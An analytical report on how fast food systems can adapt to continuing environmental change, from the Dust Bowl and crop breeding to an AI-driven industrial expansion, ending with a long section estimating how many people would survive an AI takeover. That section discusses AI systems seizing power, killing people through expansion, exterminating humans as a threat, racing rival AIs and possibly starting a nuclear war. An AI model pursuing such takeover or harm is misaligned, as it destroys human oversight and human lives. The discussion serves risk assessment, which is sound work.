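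In the moving-optimum model, a population follows a steadily moving optimum at a fixed lag. If the optimum moves ever more slowly, *Adaptation in general temporally changing environments* (2020) finds that the loss of fitness from the lag eventually disappears. But if the distance to the optimum keeps doubling and the population still closes the same share of the gap, the lag eventually doubles just as often. Every population then falls too far behind in the end, however slow the doubling.

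If the disruption levels off below the design margin, the food source can keep working for as long as people maintain it, so the margin matters more than the speed of change. *Rate-Induced Tipping in a Non-Uniformly Moving Habitat* (2026) describes a model with the same property. The population survives at any speed if its habitat moves only a short distance and stops, but it dies out if the habitat moves further at more than some critical speed.

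Even if conditions level off at a point where a new food source can still work, people need to eat while it is being built. A disruption that ruins existing farms in three months and then levels off could cause a famine before a ten-month project produces any food, even though the new source would have worked indefinitely.

### Replacing one food source with the next

People could build a series of sources, each tougher than the last. To avoid a gap in supply, they would have to start building each new source L months before the existing one stopped working. If every source had the same margin, measured from the day its construction started, the time between construction starts would equal each source's useful life.

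If a disruption doubled every 12 months, the builders in the earlier example would have to start a new project every 14 months, so they could finish each one before starting the next. If it doubled every six months, they would have to start one every two months and would have about five under construction at any time. Each would take ten months to build and would feed people for only two months.

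Each new food source would also have to withstand harsher conditions than the last. The first must withstand a disruption of 4. In the slower case, the builders start the second when the disruption has reached about 2.2, so it must withstand nearly 9, and the third must withstand just over 20. At some point engineers would run out of designs that could cope, or the disruption would harm people directly. A succession of foods could therefore carry people through a long rise in disruption, but they could be safe only if it levelled off or they made a lasting change in how they produced food.

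### What people can do that evolution cannot

The biological speed limits do not apply directly to people, who can change what they grow many times within one generation. In *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment*, Chevin, Lande and Mace (2010) expect species with long generations to tolerate only slower change, since they have fewer chances to evolve. Similarly, a food system can tolerate only slower change if its new projects have long lead times. Several other differences make adaptation easier for people.

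Natural selection responds only to conditions that a population has already met, whereas engineers can design a factory for the conditions they expect when it opens. With a perfect forecast and enough time, adaptation need not lag. But if builders planned for a doubling time of 12 months and it turned out to be six, they would have two months of food instead of 14. To get the full 14 months, they would have needed a margin of 16 instead of 4.

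People can also skip stages, whereas a species has to survive every step between its old form and its new one. A country whose climate was getting steadily hotter could go straight from wheat to single-cell protein, without first switching to maize and then to sorghum. This would save the cost of the intermediate crops, but the country would need enough stored food or surviving farmland to last until the factories were ready.

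Food production can be partly sealed off from the environment. Animals have a limited version of this ability, called plasticity, which lets individuals adjust their bodies or behaviour without genetic change. In Chevin and colleagues' model, a population that can make half of the required adjustment through plasticity can tolerate change that is twice as fast, provided plasticity doesn't reduce survival or reproduction. A food factory with filters and cooling might let in only a tenth of the outside disruption. Its margin would then be ten times as large, so the disruption could double about 3.3 more times before exceeding it, which would take 40 months if the disruption doubles every year.

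But a sealed factory still needs gas, electricity and spare parts. Each has its own margin, and production stops when the first margin runs out. Similarly, Bürger and Krall found that in evolution, when the same genes affected two traits and only one had to change, the need to keep the other unchanged always led to earlier extinction. A factory built to withstand extreme heat might also fail sooner if its cooling system made it more dependent on scarce electricity.

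People can improve their methods as they go, and this difference could matter most. Suppose the example food source starts with a margin of four and engineers double that margin every 24 months, while the disruption doubles every 12. The source then lasts 48 months instead of 24, and its useful life rises from 14 months to 38. If the margin doubled as often as the disruption, the source would never fail. However, the improvements would have to keep accelerating, and they would eventually reach physical limits.

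Finally, people may be able to slow the change. In the biological model, the optimum moves regardless of what the population does, but a government that controlled the industrial expansion could limit how fast it grew. If the disruption doubled every 12 months instead of every six, the example source's useful life would rise from two months to 14. To gain the same 12 months without slowing the disruption, builders would have to make the source four times as tough.

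## How well have farmers kept up with lasting and continuing change?

People can in principle adapt much faster than species evolve, but farmers have often adapted slowly. After severe soil erosion in the 1930s, farmers on the American Plains recovered less than a quarter of what they had lost. Between 1980 and 2000, American farmers barely reduced the damage that hot weather does to maize. Harvests grew anyway, because better seed and more fertiliser raised yields faster than the changing climate lowered them.

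### After the Dust Bowl

In the 1930s, drought killed crops across much of the American Plains, and wind and rain carried off the bare soil. Wetter weather had returned by the end of the decade, but many areas had lost more than three quarters of their topsoil, and that loss outlasted the drought.

Hornbeck (2012), in *The Enduring Impact of the American Dust Bowl*, followed 779 counties from 1910 to the 1990s. He compared badly eroded counties with less eroded ones in the same state that had similar farms, populations and land prices before the disaster. In simplified form, his statistical model is

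change since 1930 = a × share of county with medium erosion + b × share with high erosion + effects of the state and the county's earlier characteristics

He estimated a and b separately for different periods to see how long the damage lasted. By 1940, farmland had lost 30 per cent of its value in high-erosion counties and 17 per cent in medium-erosion counties, relative to low-erosion counties. Farm revenue per acre had fallen by 27 and 16 per cent respectively.

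The price of a field reflects all the income that buyers expect from it. Prices fell by about the same percentage as revenue, which implies that buyers expected little adaptation by farmers. They were largely right, since revenue recovered only partially over the following decades. Hornbeck concludes from these comparisons that changes in farming made up for less than 25 per cent of the initial loss.

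Erosion hurt wheat more than hay, and crops more than pasture, and government advisers recommended switching to hay and pasture. But farmers in eroded counties mostly waited 15 to 30 years before they changed how they used their land. Many could not borrow the money to switch during the Great Depression, and Hornbeck found some evidence that land use changed faster where farmers had better access to capital.

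Most of the adjustment came from people moving away or choosing not to move in. By 1940, the population of high-erosion counties had fallen by 12 per cent relative to low-erosion counties, and by 1960 the gap was more than a fifth. Unemployment was only one percentage point higher in 1940, and the difference had disappeared by 1950, mainly because there were fewer workers. Hornbeck's later study, *Dust Bowl Migrants*, found that the disaster only modestly affected average wages in 1939.

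So the people recovered much better than the land did, because they could move to places that had jobs and food. Moving would help far less if conditions were getting worse everywhere.

Hornbeck's figures overstate the absolute losses, because smaller harvests in eroded counties probably raised crop prices and helped farmers elsewhere. He roughly estimates that land values fell by 25 and 12 per cent in absolute terms. The population gap also overstates the absolute loss, because it counts a family that moved from an eroded county to a less eroded one twice.

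### Do farmers get used to heat?

A warming climate is a growing disruption, so farmers have to keep adapting. Burke and Emerick (2016), in *Adaptation to Climate Change*, tested whether farmers in the eastern United States adapted between 1980 and 2000. Some counties warmed by more than 1 °C, while others cooled slightly. The American Economic Association's *Can American agriculture adapt to a hotter climate?* (2016) gives the example of two Iowa counties 80 miles apart, one of which warmed by about half a degree while the other cooled.

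Warmth helps maize up to about 29 °C and harms it above that. Burke and Emerick measured harmful heat in degree-days, where one degree-day is 24 hours at one degree above that threshold. They first compared hot and cool years in the same county, which shows what heat does when farmers have no time to prepare. Then they compared average yields around 1980 with those around 2000. If farmers had adapted, each extra degree-day should have done less damage over the 20 years than it did from one year to the next.

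In the short run, a degree-day reduced maize yields by 0.56 per cent. In the long run it reduced them by 0.44 per cent, so

share of damage avoided = 1 − 0.44 / 0.56 ≈ 21 per cent

Neither this improvement nor the 32 per cent improvement for soybeans can be distinguished from zero. Burke and Emerick conclude that farmers had avoided less than half of the damage, and more likely none. Total crop revenue might have held up better if farmers had switched to more suitable crops, but it did not.

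In *Did farmers in the Eastern US adapt to climate change?*, the economist Emanuele Massetti (2015) objected to an early version of the study, arguing that one should first ask whether the region's climate had changed. If the years around 2000 had happened to be hot, there would have been no trend to adapt to, and the two estimates would have matched no matter how adaptable farmers were.

In their online appendix, Burke and Emerick tested whether random variation could explain the warming by generating 1,000 artificial weather records with the same year-to-year variation but no trend. Real counties had warmed much more than the artificial ones. They also tried averaging over up to 27 years, which removes more of the random weather. If random weather had been hiding successful adaptation, the estimated damage should have shrunk, but it grew slightly.

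So the warming was probably real, but farmers may have struggled to notice it. In one of the appendix's simulations, a farmer has to detect that the average temperature is 0.5 °C higher than she thought, while individual years typically differ from the average by about 2.4 °C. Twenty years of her own records would leave an uncertainty of about 2.4 / √20 ≈ 0.5 °C, about as large as the difference she has to detect. Rapid change would be easier to notice but would leave less time to respond.

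Farmers may also have adapted before 1980. When Burke and Emerick included data back to 1950, the estimated damage from each degree-day was greater, which might mean that maize farming had become less sensitive to heat by the end of the twentieth century. But if farmers kept adapting as little as they did between 1980 and 2000, maize yields in the region would be about 15 per cent lower by 2050 than without climate change, a loss similar to that caused by the severe drought of 2012.

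### Adaptation worldwide

American maize farmers may not be typical. *Impacts of climate change on global agriculture accounting for adaptation* (Hultgren et al., 2025) covers six staple crops in 12,658 regions, which together account for two thirds of the world's crop calories. The researchers could not observe every decision farmers made, so they inferred adaptation from how harvests responded to weather in different places. If hot weather does less damage in a hot region than in a cool one, farmers in the hot region have presumably learned to deal with it. The researchers then assumed that farmers with similar climates, incomes and irrigation make similar decisions, so they expected harvests in a warming region to respond to weather more like harvests in places that are already hot.

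By one estimate, each degree of global warming reduces food production by about 120 kilocalories per person per day. If emissions stay high, adaptation and rising incomes would offset 23 per cent of the losses in 2050 and 34 per cent by the end of the century. With moderate emissions, they would offset only 6 and 12 per cent.

By 2100, adaptation would avoid 79 per cent of the losses from climate change for rice but have no detectable effect for wheat. The largest losses would be in rich farming regions such as the American Midwest, where the climate is mild and farmers have had little reason to prepare for heat. Yields in these regions could fall by up to 41 per cent with very high emissions. A country's wealth and past harvests may therefore be poor guides to how well its farms would cope with new conditions.

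This method suits slow change better than fast change. Farmers in hot regions have had generations to choose crops and build irrigation, but farmers in a region that warmed within a few years would not have that time. The estimate may still be too pessimistic about slow change, which allows time for inventions and for farmers to plough new land.

Computer simulations of crops give more hopeful results. *A global dataset for the projected impacts of climate change* combines many of them and finds an average yield loss of 11 per cent without adaptation and 4.6 per cent with it. If the two groups of simulations are comparable, adaptation would avoid more than half of this loss. However, modellers choose which adaptations farmers will make, so the simulations are better evidence of what farmers could do than of what they have done.

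### Why new varieties arrive late

Farmers often need seed that nobody has bred yet. In *Current warming will reduce yields unless maize breeding and seed systems adapt*, Challinor, Koehler and colleagues (2016) calculated how much Africa would warm while a new maize variety was being bred and delivered to farmers.

Maize ripens after it has accumulated a certain amount of warmth, so it grows faster in a hotter climate. In simplified form,

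days to ripen = warmth needed / (average temperature − base temperature)

The plant does not develop below a base temperature of about 8 °C. A variety that ripens in 120 days at 24 °C needs 120 × (24 − 8) = 1,920 degree-days. At 25 °C, it ripens in 1,920 / (25 − 8) ≈ 113 days, so it gets a week less of sunlight and rain and produces less grain.

Breeders could replace it with a variety that needs more warmth, but this takes a long time. They find suitable parent plants, then cross them and select among the offspring over many seasons. Government agencies then test the new variety, seed companies grow enough seed to sell, and farmers have to hear about it and decide to buy it. The table shows the fastest and slowest cases.

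| Stage | Fastest case | Slowest case |
|---|---:|---:|
| Finding parent plants | 0 years | 4 years |
| Breeding | 6 years | 9 years |
| Official testing, seed production and adoption | about 4 years | 21 years |
| Total | about 10 years | 34 years |

If the climate warms by 0.3 °C per decade, fields will be 0.3 °C warmer by the end of the fastest case, which takes ten years, and 1 °C warmer by the end of the slowest. African farmers then commonly use a maize variety for another 13 years, during which it becomes even less suited to the temperature. In the slowest case, with high emissions, Challinor and colleagues expect this mismatch between crop and temperature to reduce the maize harvest by 2.5 to 5 per cent in most of Africa. According to the University of Leeds' *Crop breeding is not keeping pace with climate change*, crops stayed matched to the temperature until 2050 only in the ten-year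 case.

Breeders can also prepare for future heat by growing plants in heated greenhouses or at unusually hot sites. For the African lowlands, Challinor and colleagues suggest breeding at half a degree above the temperature in 2015. This target is cautious because a variety bred for too much warming would ripen slowly and might still be in the field when the rains ended. Plants that do well in a greenhouse may do badly outdoors.

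Adapting in advance requires a good forecast. Stanford University (2025) reports that climate models largely failed to predict how much the air would dry in temperate regions such as Europe and China. Breeders had developed slower-maturing varieties to take advantage of longer growing seasons, but these may have been the wrong choice for drier conditions.

### Could AI speed up breeding?

AI could help breeders search seed collections, measure plants from aerial photographs and predict from genetic data which crosses will do best. In 2016, Challinor and colleagues recommended computer predictions, automated measurement and better genetic tools.

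But these methods would mainly shorten the first two stages in the table. Even if AI made both instant, farmers would still wait 21 years in the slowest case and about four in the fastest. Breeding can't become instant anyway, because plants need time to grow. The fastest case allows six years with two growing seasons a year, or 12 seasons. If breeders grew 120-day maize in greenhouses without a break, 12 seasons would still take almost four years. AI could reduce the number of seasons by choosing better parents, but someone would still have to test the plants outdoors.

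The later stages depend more on institutions. Governments could combine several tests into one, accept test results from neighbouring countries and help seed companies pay for larger seed farms. Breeders could involve farmers from the start, so that some were already growing the variety when it was approved. In an emergency, governments could probably cut much of the 21 years, since a lot of that time goes on regulation, marketing and persuasion.

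It is faster still to use a variety that already exists somewhere else, as the nuclear winter plans do with potatoes and rapeseed.

### Rising yields in a warming climate

The best reason for optimism is that harvests kept growing while the climate got worse. World wheat yields have roughly doubled since the mid-1970s. Some of that growth came from adapting to the climate. *Global crop yields can be lifted by timely adaptation of growing periods* notes that American maize yields rose despite warming, partly because farmers sowed earlier and chose varieties with a longer season.

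But much of the growth came from fertiliser and improved varieties, which would have raised yields in a stable climate too. Research by David Lobell and Stefania Di Tommaso estimates that climate trends have left yields of wheat 10 per cent, maize 4 per cent and barley 13 per cent lower than they would otherwise be (described in Re Soil Foundation, 2025). The researchers acknowledge that these losses may seem trivial beside the overall rise in yields, but say they can still have important effects on food prices (Carbon Brief, *Global wheat yields would be 10% higher without climate change*).

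A field might produce 100 sacks of grain in a normal year and 90 in a hot one. After decades of progress, it might produce 200 in a normal year and 180 in a hot one. The farmer now harvests twice as much in a hot year, but heat still destroys a tenth of the crop. This is how yields could rise so much during the period when Burke and Emerick found almost no adaptation to heat.

For people who need to eat, the total harvest matters more than the reason it grew, so general progress can protect them as long as it stays ahead of the damage. Wheat yields doubled over 50 years, growing by about 1.4 per cent a year. A loss of 10 per cent over the same period is about 0.2 per cent a year, so yields would have grown by about 1.6 per cent a year without it. The damage would have cancelled out all the progress if it had built up about eight times as fast. That faster rate is a very rough estimate of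 the critical rate of change for wheat farming over the past half-century.

The comparison assumes that progress would have continued at the same pace. Much of that progress depended on fertiliser, which might not stay cheap in a growing AI economy.

Researchers can also direct their work towards the crops that suffer most. *Does Directed Innovation Mitigate Climate Damage?* (Moscona and Sastry, 2023) estimates that this work has offset 20 per cent of the potential climate losses in American farmland value since 1960, and could offset 13 per cent of the projected damage by 2100. But *The Problems with Poor Proxies* (Fitzgerald, 2024) points out that the study's measure of exposure to innovation actually measures how much heat each crop experiences nationally. This is almost identical to the crop's local heat, so it may be hard to learn much about innovation from the data.

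### Soft and hard limits

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, distinguishes soft and hard limits to adaptation. At a soft limit, people could in principle avoid intolerable harm but currently cannot, perhaps because they lack money or the technology is not ready. At a hard limit, no action they could take would prevent that harm.

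Dust Bowl farmers who could not get a loan to switch from wheat to pasture had reached a soft limit, which a government could have removed by lending them the money. The long wait for new maize varieties is also a soft limit, at least in part.

Hard limits are more difficult to identify. *Climate change threatens crop diversity at low latitudes* (2025) compared future climates with the conditions in which farmers now grow 30 types of crop. Even with 1.5 to 2 °C of global warming, some cropland near the equator would have a climate in which nobody currently grows any of the 30, and the area would increase considerably beyond 2 °C. Breeders might still develop crops for that land, but farmers there could no longer adapt by copying a warmer region, the kind of adaptation that Hultgren and colleagues measure.

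A complete lack of rain would be closer to a hard limit for farmers without irrigation. *Climate change will reduce maize yields unless breeding and seed systems adapt*, from CCAFS, an international research programme on farming and climate, warns that even the best crop variety is useless if the rains fail completely, and that some people may have to give up farming.

Whether a limit is hard also depends on what people are trying to save. Extreme heat could make it impossible to grow wheat in a region, but people there could still eat protein made in a cooled factory if they could afford the gas and electricity. If an industrial expansion made that energy too expensive for them, they would face a soft limit instead.

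### When change takes years instead of decades

If an AI economy's energy use doubled every year for ten years, its waste heat would warm the climate by 2 °C. About half of that warming would come in the final year, and 1 °C a year is roughly 40 times the recent rate. Even if a breeding programme took only ten years, the climate would be 2 °C warmer by the time its first seed was ready. If energy use doubled again the next year, the warming would reach about 4 °C.

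People could adapt faster in an emergency than the farmers in these studies did. People facing starvation would have much stronger reasons to change than farmers whose yields were falling by a fraction of a per cent a year. They could also build food factories, which no farmer in these studies needed to consider, and governments could drop rules that normally delay new seed by years.

But farmers in these studies also had banks, roads, working governments and markets that supplied food from elsewhere, all of which people might lack after an AI takeover. The share of yields or land value they saved cannot be converted into a share of people who would survive. A country that could import food or redirect animal feed to people might withstand a harvest loss that could cause a famine in a country that could do neither.

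## Would adaptability change how many people survive an AI takeover?

After a takeover, AI systems might ignore the survivors, cover their farmland with machines, or keep them alive in shelters. Farming skills and food factories would help a lot in some of these situations and hardly at all in others. So estimates of how many people would survive depend mostly on what the AI systems would do, and only partly on how well people can adapt.

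### People in places an AI might never visit

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament the institute ran in 2022. In it, 169 people forecast long-term dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, with rewards for accuracy and persuasive arguments. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

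Several teams argued that an AI would find it extremely hard to kill nearly everyone. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara, and perhaps ten thousand live in uncontacted tribes. An AI would gain little by searching every island and jungle village for survivors. Another team argued that an AI would have no reason to exterminate such people because, like raccoons, they would pose little threat to it. If an AI did attack, people could defend themselves with several powerful armies and a great deal of ingenuity.

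The median superforecaster gave a 0.38 per cent chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3 per cent. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 2.13 and 12 per cent. Dividing the first pair of figures by the second suggests that superforecasters expected roughly 18 per cent of such catastrophes to end in extinction, and experts roughly 25 per cent. Both groups therefore expected most AI catastrophes to leave survivors, but they disagreed much more about whether a catastrophe would happen.

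Superforecasters considered a nuclear catastrophe nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but they thought AI was about ten times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests this is because people could survive many disasters in a bunker or on a remote island, but an AI could search for them there.

Living far from everyone else protects people from attacks on cities, and perhaps from a pandemic, but not from a change that affects the whole planet. The people who depend least on industry depend most directly on their surroundings. A tribe in the Amazon can live without world trade but not without the forest, and it has no factories to fall back on. Some forecasters raised this problem themselves. One team imagined an AI removing oxygen from the air to stop metal from corroding, and another pointed out that computers run best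 at temperatures colder than people need.

Participants stopped updating their forecasts in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's near-term questions had answers, and the two groups had done about equally well on them overall. This gives little reason to trust one group over the other about extinction, which is a very different kind of question.

Forecasts also depend on the period they cover. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 1 per cent by 2100 and 3 per cent by 2200, assuming AI could do all human work by 2070. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project that brought together people sceptical of AI risk and people concerned about it. The two groups disagreed less when they considered the next thousand years, or harms such as a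 large fall in population, but they still disagreed about whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI.

### Can people outlast an expansion that keeps going?

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On his podcast The Great Simplification (2025), Nate Hagens asked Soares whether an AI would kill even people in the Amazon or near the North Pole. Soares said it would if companies used anything like today's methods to build a superintelligence, meaning an AI that beats every human at every mental task. He argued that most goals are easier to achieve in a transformed world, and that people could survive very few of the possible transformations.

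In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares said that people tend to die as a side effect if AI systems that do not care about them use the world's resources for their own ends. He does not expect the AI to hate anyone.

*Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* answers the tournament forecasters. It accepts that people in remote places might escape a nuclear or biological attack, and that an AI might leave them alone as long as they did not start rebuilding civilisation. But the AI's industry might still capture all the sun's energy, heat the Earth's surface, or cool it almost to absolute zero to make computers more efficient. People have learned to live in deserts and on Arctic coasts, but both have breathable air and some way of getting food.

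Under these assumptions, adaptation can only give people more time. Even food sources that could withstand a thousand times more disruption would last only about ten doubling times longer, or ten years if the disruption doubled every year.

*The future of growth* (Vinding, 2017) notes that exponential growth in nature tends to slow sooner or later, and argues that physics makes the same inevitable for the economy. AISafety.info agrees that growth must end, but places the limits far beyond what people could survive. Survival depends on whether growth stops before people run out of ways to adapt.

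Soares's claim about possible transformations is also weaker than it seems. Most conceivable versions of the Earth would be deadly, but we can't infer from this how likely an AI is to choose one of them. Companies train AI on human writing and try to make it helpful, so its goals are not a random draw from all possible goals. Soares replies that good behaviour in training is poor evidence of what a much more capable AI would want. Similarly, humans' taste for sugar and fat helped them eat well until they learned to make biscuits and fast food.

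*But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people. Such an AI could burn plants and animals for fuel. Soares roughly recalls that a square metre of living matter contains about ten times the energy of the sunlight that falls on it in a day. The AI could collect this small amount of energy only once, but it would have no reason to give it up. It would also have a reason to remove people, who might otherwise build a rival superintelligence.

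Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research notes on deaths from a takeover, agrees with much of this. He expects that everyone would die, probably because of industrial expansion, if AI systems held all the power and had no reason to keep people alive. But he disagrees with Soares about how likely AI systems are to lack such a reason.

### The price of sparing people

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, set out the case for survival in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*. He thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths. He sees climate damage from rapid industrialisation as the main danger from an AI's pursuit of resources, but guesses that keeping the Earth liveable would delay the AI's growth by "more like a month than a year".

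If an AI expected to use the resources of space for a billion years, a one-month delay would lose it only one part in 12 billion of that time. Christiano guesses that killing people would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. A trillionth of humanity's yearly output is about $100, and people spend far more than that on many things they hardly care about. If sparing people would take so small a share of an AI's resources, even a very slight wish to do so could save them.

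Greenblatt makes a similar argument but estimates separately how long keeping people alive and preserving the Earth would delay an AI. The AI could build at full speed until it had enough industry to make shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then continue. He thinks this would probably delay it by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Leaving the Earth intact and doing more of the growth in space would delay it longer, probably by less than a year and almost certainly by less than three. So an AI that cared only slightly about people might keep them alive but still destroy every farm on Earth.

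Christiano thinks an AI's slight concern for people could fail to protect them in several ways. The AI might be so impatient that even a month's delay seemed too long. It might never act on such a minor priority, as often happens in human organisations. Or several AI systems might be racing each other, and any that slowed down to protect people would lose. He considers conflict between AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A few days' lead would barely change the total resources available, but it could decide which AI got them. Soares expects one AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, which would leave less time for such a race.

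Some readers of Greenblatt's notes objected that a billionth of the reachable universe is still an enormous amount. An AI that weighed people's survival against its other uses for those resources might choose the other uses. The argument therefore holds only if the AI is willing to give up a small share of its resources, however much that share is worth in absolute terms.

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a different objection, that keeping people alive and well would require an AI to care about them in exactly the right way. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat other animals alive. Similarly, an AI that liked having people around might still want to alter them. It might also copy their brains into a computer, or decide that all animals count equally and build a paradise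 for nematode worms.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives a more hopeful view of how people would be treated. Farmers make animals suffer because they get something valuable from the animals, but a mature superintelligence would have no use for people, so it wouldn't have that reason to mistreat them. If it were strong enough not to fear people, it could look after them with a fraction of whatever resources it had set aside for them.

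### How Greenblatt reaches his estimates

Greenblatt estimates that an AI takeover would kill about 50 per cent of people, averaged across all the ways it might go. He puts the chance of extinction at about 25 per cent, including 15 per cent from industrial expansion.

He starts with an 85 per cent chance that the AI systems would have at least a slight motivation to keep people alive. This could come from their training or from a deal, for example with aliens who would pay for people's survival. He then allows a 20 per cent chance that slight motivation would not be enough:

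0.85 × (1 − 0.20) ≈ 0.7

He also sees a 30 per cent chance that the AI systems would care considerably more, which lowers the 20 per cent to about 15. They might also not want to expand quickly. After these adjustments, he estimates that industrial expansion would kill a large share of people in about 25 per cent of takeovers and everyone in 15 per cent.

The table shows how he combines this with other causes of death.

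| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Effect on the number of deaths |
|---|---:|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | Kills about 30% of people on average |
| AI systems that want people dead | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% | Kills about 25% of people on average |
| All causes | about 25% | Kill about 50% of people on average |

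The rows overlap, because a person whom the takeover kills cannot die again from the expansion. Greenblatt estimates that about 35 per cent of people would die in the takeovers that do not end in extinction, so

expected deaths = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.5

These numbers are guesses, and Greenblatt calls the subject very speculative. In an earlier comment on Soares's post, he put the chance of extinction at one in three, then revised it downwards. The result depends heavily on the first step, the 85 per cent chance that AI systems would care at least a little. One reader of the notes put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. At that level, slight motivation would exist and be enough in only 8 to 12 per cent of takeovers.

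### Would a takeover stop halfway?

John Clark Levin, who writes about the future of AI, replied to Greenblatt that a superintelligence would probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone. He doubts that people would let the AI's expansion kill them without a fight. If they learned that the oceans were about to boil, he argues, they would resist desperately. Either they would defeat the AI before it became too strong, or it would exterminate them to end the threat.

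Levin also argues that societies cope well under pressure until their defences fail. In a pandemic, hospitals keep deaths low until they have too many patients, and then deaths can rise more than tenfold. Power grids, armies and supply chains could fail in the same way, as can a food system that relies on large stores.

His third argument is that an AI would need a very particular combination of power and intentions to kill about half of humanity. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. Roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share.

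The comparison suits a sudden attack better than a famine. Passengers are all in the same crash, but a famine would affect countries differently because their climates, food stocks and industries vary widely. In the nuclear winter models, the share of people who could eat ranges from 15 per cent to everyone, depending on trade and preparation. Hunger could therefore kill an intermediate share of humanity if the AI did not kill the survivors and conditions stopped getting worse.

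Levin also questions whether an AI would even weigh the disadvantages of sparing people. When today's systems defy their users, they often behave erratically or take on a malicious persona. A more powerful system with similar faults might kill people even if doing so harmed its own long-term plans.

He gives a 29 per cent chance that everyone dies or that only a tiny fraction of people survive in zoo-like conditions. He gives another 8 per cent to a superintelligence killing between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and 63 per cent to it killing fewer than 1 per cent. These figures do not assume a takeover. If a takeover does happen, he expects about 89 per cent of people to die. The numbers fit together if the first two outcomes are the takeovers and about half of people die in the second:

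(29 + 8 × 0.5) / (29 + 8) ≈ 0.89

Levin's 89 per cent should be compared with Greenblatt's 50 per cent, since both assume a takeover. Without that assumption, Levin's figures imply that about a third of people would die on average.

### What counts as extinction

Estimates of extinction are harder to compare, because forecasters define it differently.

| Forecast | Assumes a takeover? | Outcome | Probability |
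|---|---|---|---:|
| Superforecasters | No | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts | No | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 | 3% |
| Greenblatt | Yes | A takeover kills every human within 300 years | 25% |
| Levin | No | Everyone dies, or a tiny fraction survive in zoo-like conditions | 29% |

If 4,000 people survived on Arctic islands, humanity would be extinct by the tournament's definition but not by Greenblatt's. If an AI kept 10,000 people in a comfortable enclosure, humanity would not be extinct by either definition, but the outcome would fall within Levin's 29 per cent. Greenblatt also counts a person as dead if their brain is rewired so drastically that they become someone else, or if their mind is copied into a computer and they would object to this on reflection.

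These definitions matter for judging adaptability because preventing extinction and saving lives can require different efforts. A refuge for 5,000 people could prevent extinction by the tournament's definition, but it would save fewer than one person in a million. Feeding billions requires farms or factories on a vast scale.

Greenblatt and Levin agree that the exact death toll should have little effect on what people do about AI risk. The toll matters more for food planning, since a food source helps only if the people it could feed survive the takeover.

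### When food preparations could save lives

A takeover could begin with a disaster that later fades. One reader of Greenblatt's notes suggested that an AI might start a nuclear war because it could rebuild with robots while people struggled to recover. Greenblatt guessed that a large war would kill less than a quarter of humanity, and saw no strong argument that nuclear winter would kill far more. The food models are much less reassuring. Without trade, 15 per cent of people could be fed in the worst month if there were no adaptation, and 68 per cent if there were. Preparation could therefore save billions of lives if the AI left the survivors enough land and industry to carry out the plan.

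Adaptability could save as many people if the takeover failed. The AI might have started a war or disabled power grids before people stopped it. Greenblatt's estimates for the period after a takeover do not cover this case, but survivors would need food just as urgently, and they would again control their own industry.

Adaptation could also determine how many people survived an expansion that stalled. If robots ran short of some essential material after a few doublings, people might face higher prices and a climate that had warmed somewhat and then stabilized. New crops and food factories could feed people for decades, but they would need land and energy that the machines' owners might prefer to keep.

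An AI might also spare people without feeding them. Suppose it left them a tenth of the world's cropland, with the same average soil and climate as today, but no fuel or fertiliser. At the yields Moersdorf and colleagues estimate for farming without industry, the land could support very roughly 800 million people if they ate nearly all the crops themselves. Far fewer would survive if farmers were unprepared, so preparation could greatly increase the number of survivors even though the land could not support most of today's population.

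The month-long delay in Christiano's and Greenblatt's arguments measures how much growth the AI would give up. An AI might use all of that delay to move people into shelters, so it would not give people time to prepare. Even a year would be too short to build a first protein factory, though it might be enough for seaweed farms and simple greenhouses. A slow start to the expansion would help much more. In Binder's simulation, electricity generation takes four years to double, which would be long enough to build many factories if people still controlled the materials.

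People who can live in harsher conditions might also be easier for an AI to spare. Suppose an AI would have to slow down for a year to keep the climate suitable for wheat, but only for a month if people could live on food from sealed factories. An AI that cared about people but was racing a rival might accept a month's delay but not a year's. The difference would matter less to a patient AI with no rivals, which could easily accept either delay. The factories would also need gas and electricity, so they would shorten the delay but use other resources.

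Adaptability would not help against an AI that was trying to kill everyone, or one that kept expanding, indifferent to people, until the planet was uninhabitable. It also would not matter much in a shelter where the AI supplied everything. People there might have to get used to unfamiliar food, but their survival would depend on whether the AI kept providing it.

Greenblatt's figures allow a rough estimate of how much adaptation could reduce deaths from industrial expansion. He expects the expansion to kill 30 per cent of people on average. About half of those deaths occur in cases where everyone dies, and the rest, about 14 per cent of humanity, occur in cases that leave survivors. If adaptation saved everyone in the second group from the expansion, total expected deaths would fall from about 50 to about 40 per cent of humanity. The fall is smaller than 14 points because the takeover itself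 would kill some of the same people. Adaptation might reduce deaths further by feeding people after a war, or by allowing some people to survive in cases where everyone would otherwise die. It would achieve much less if Levin is right that few takeovers leave large numbers of survivors.

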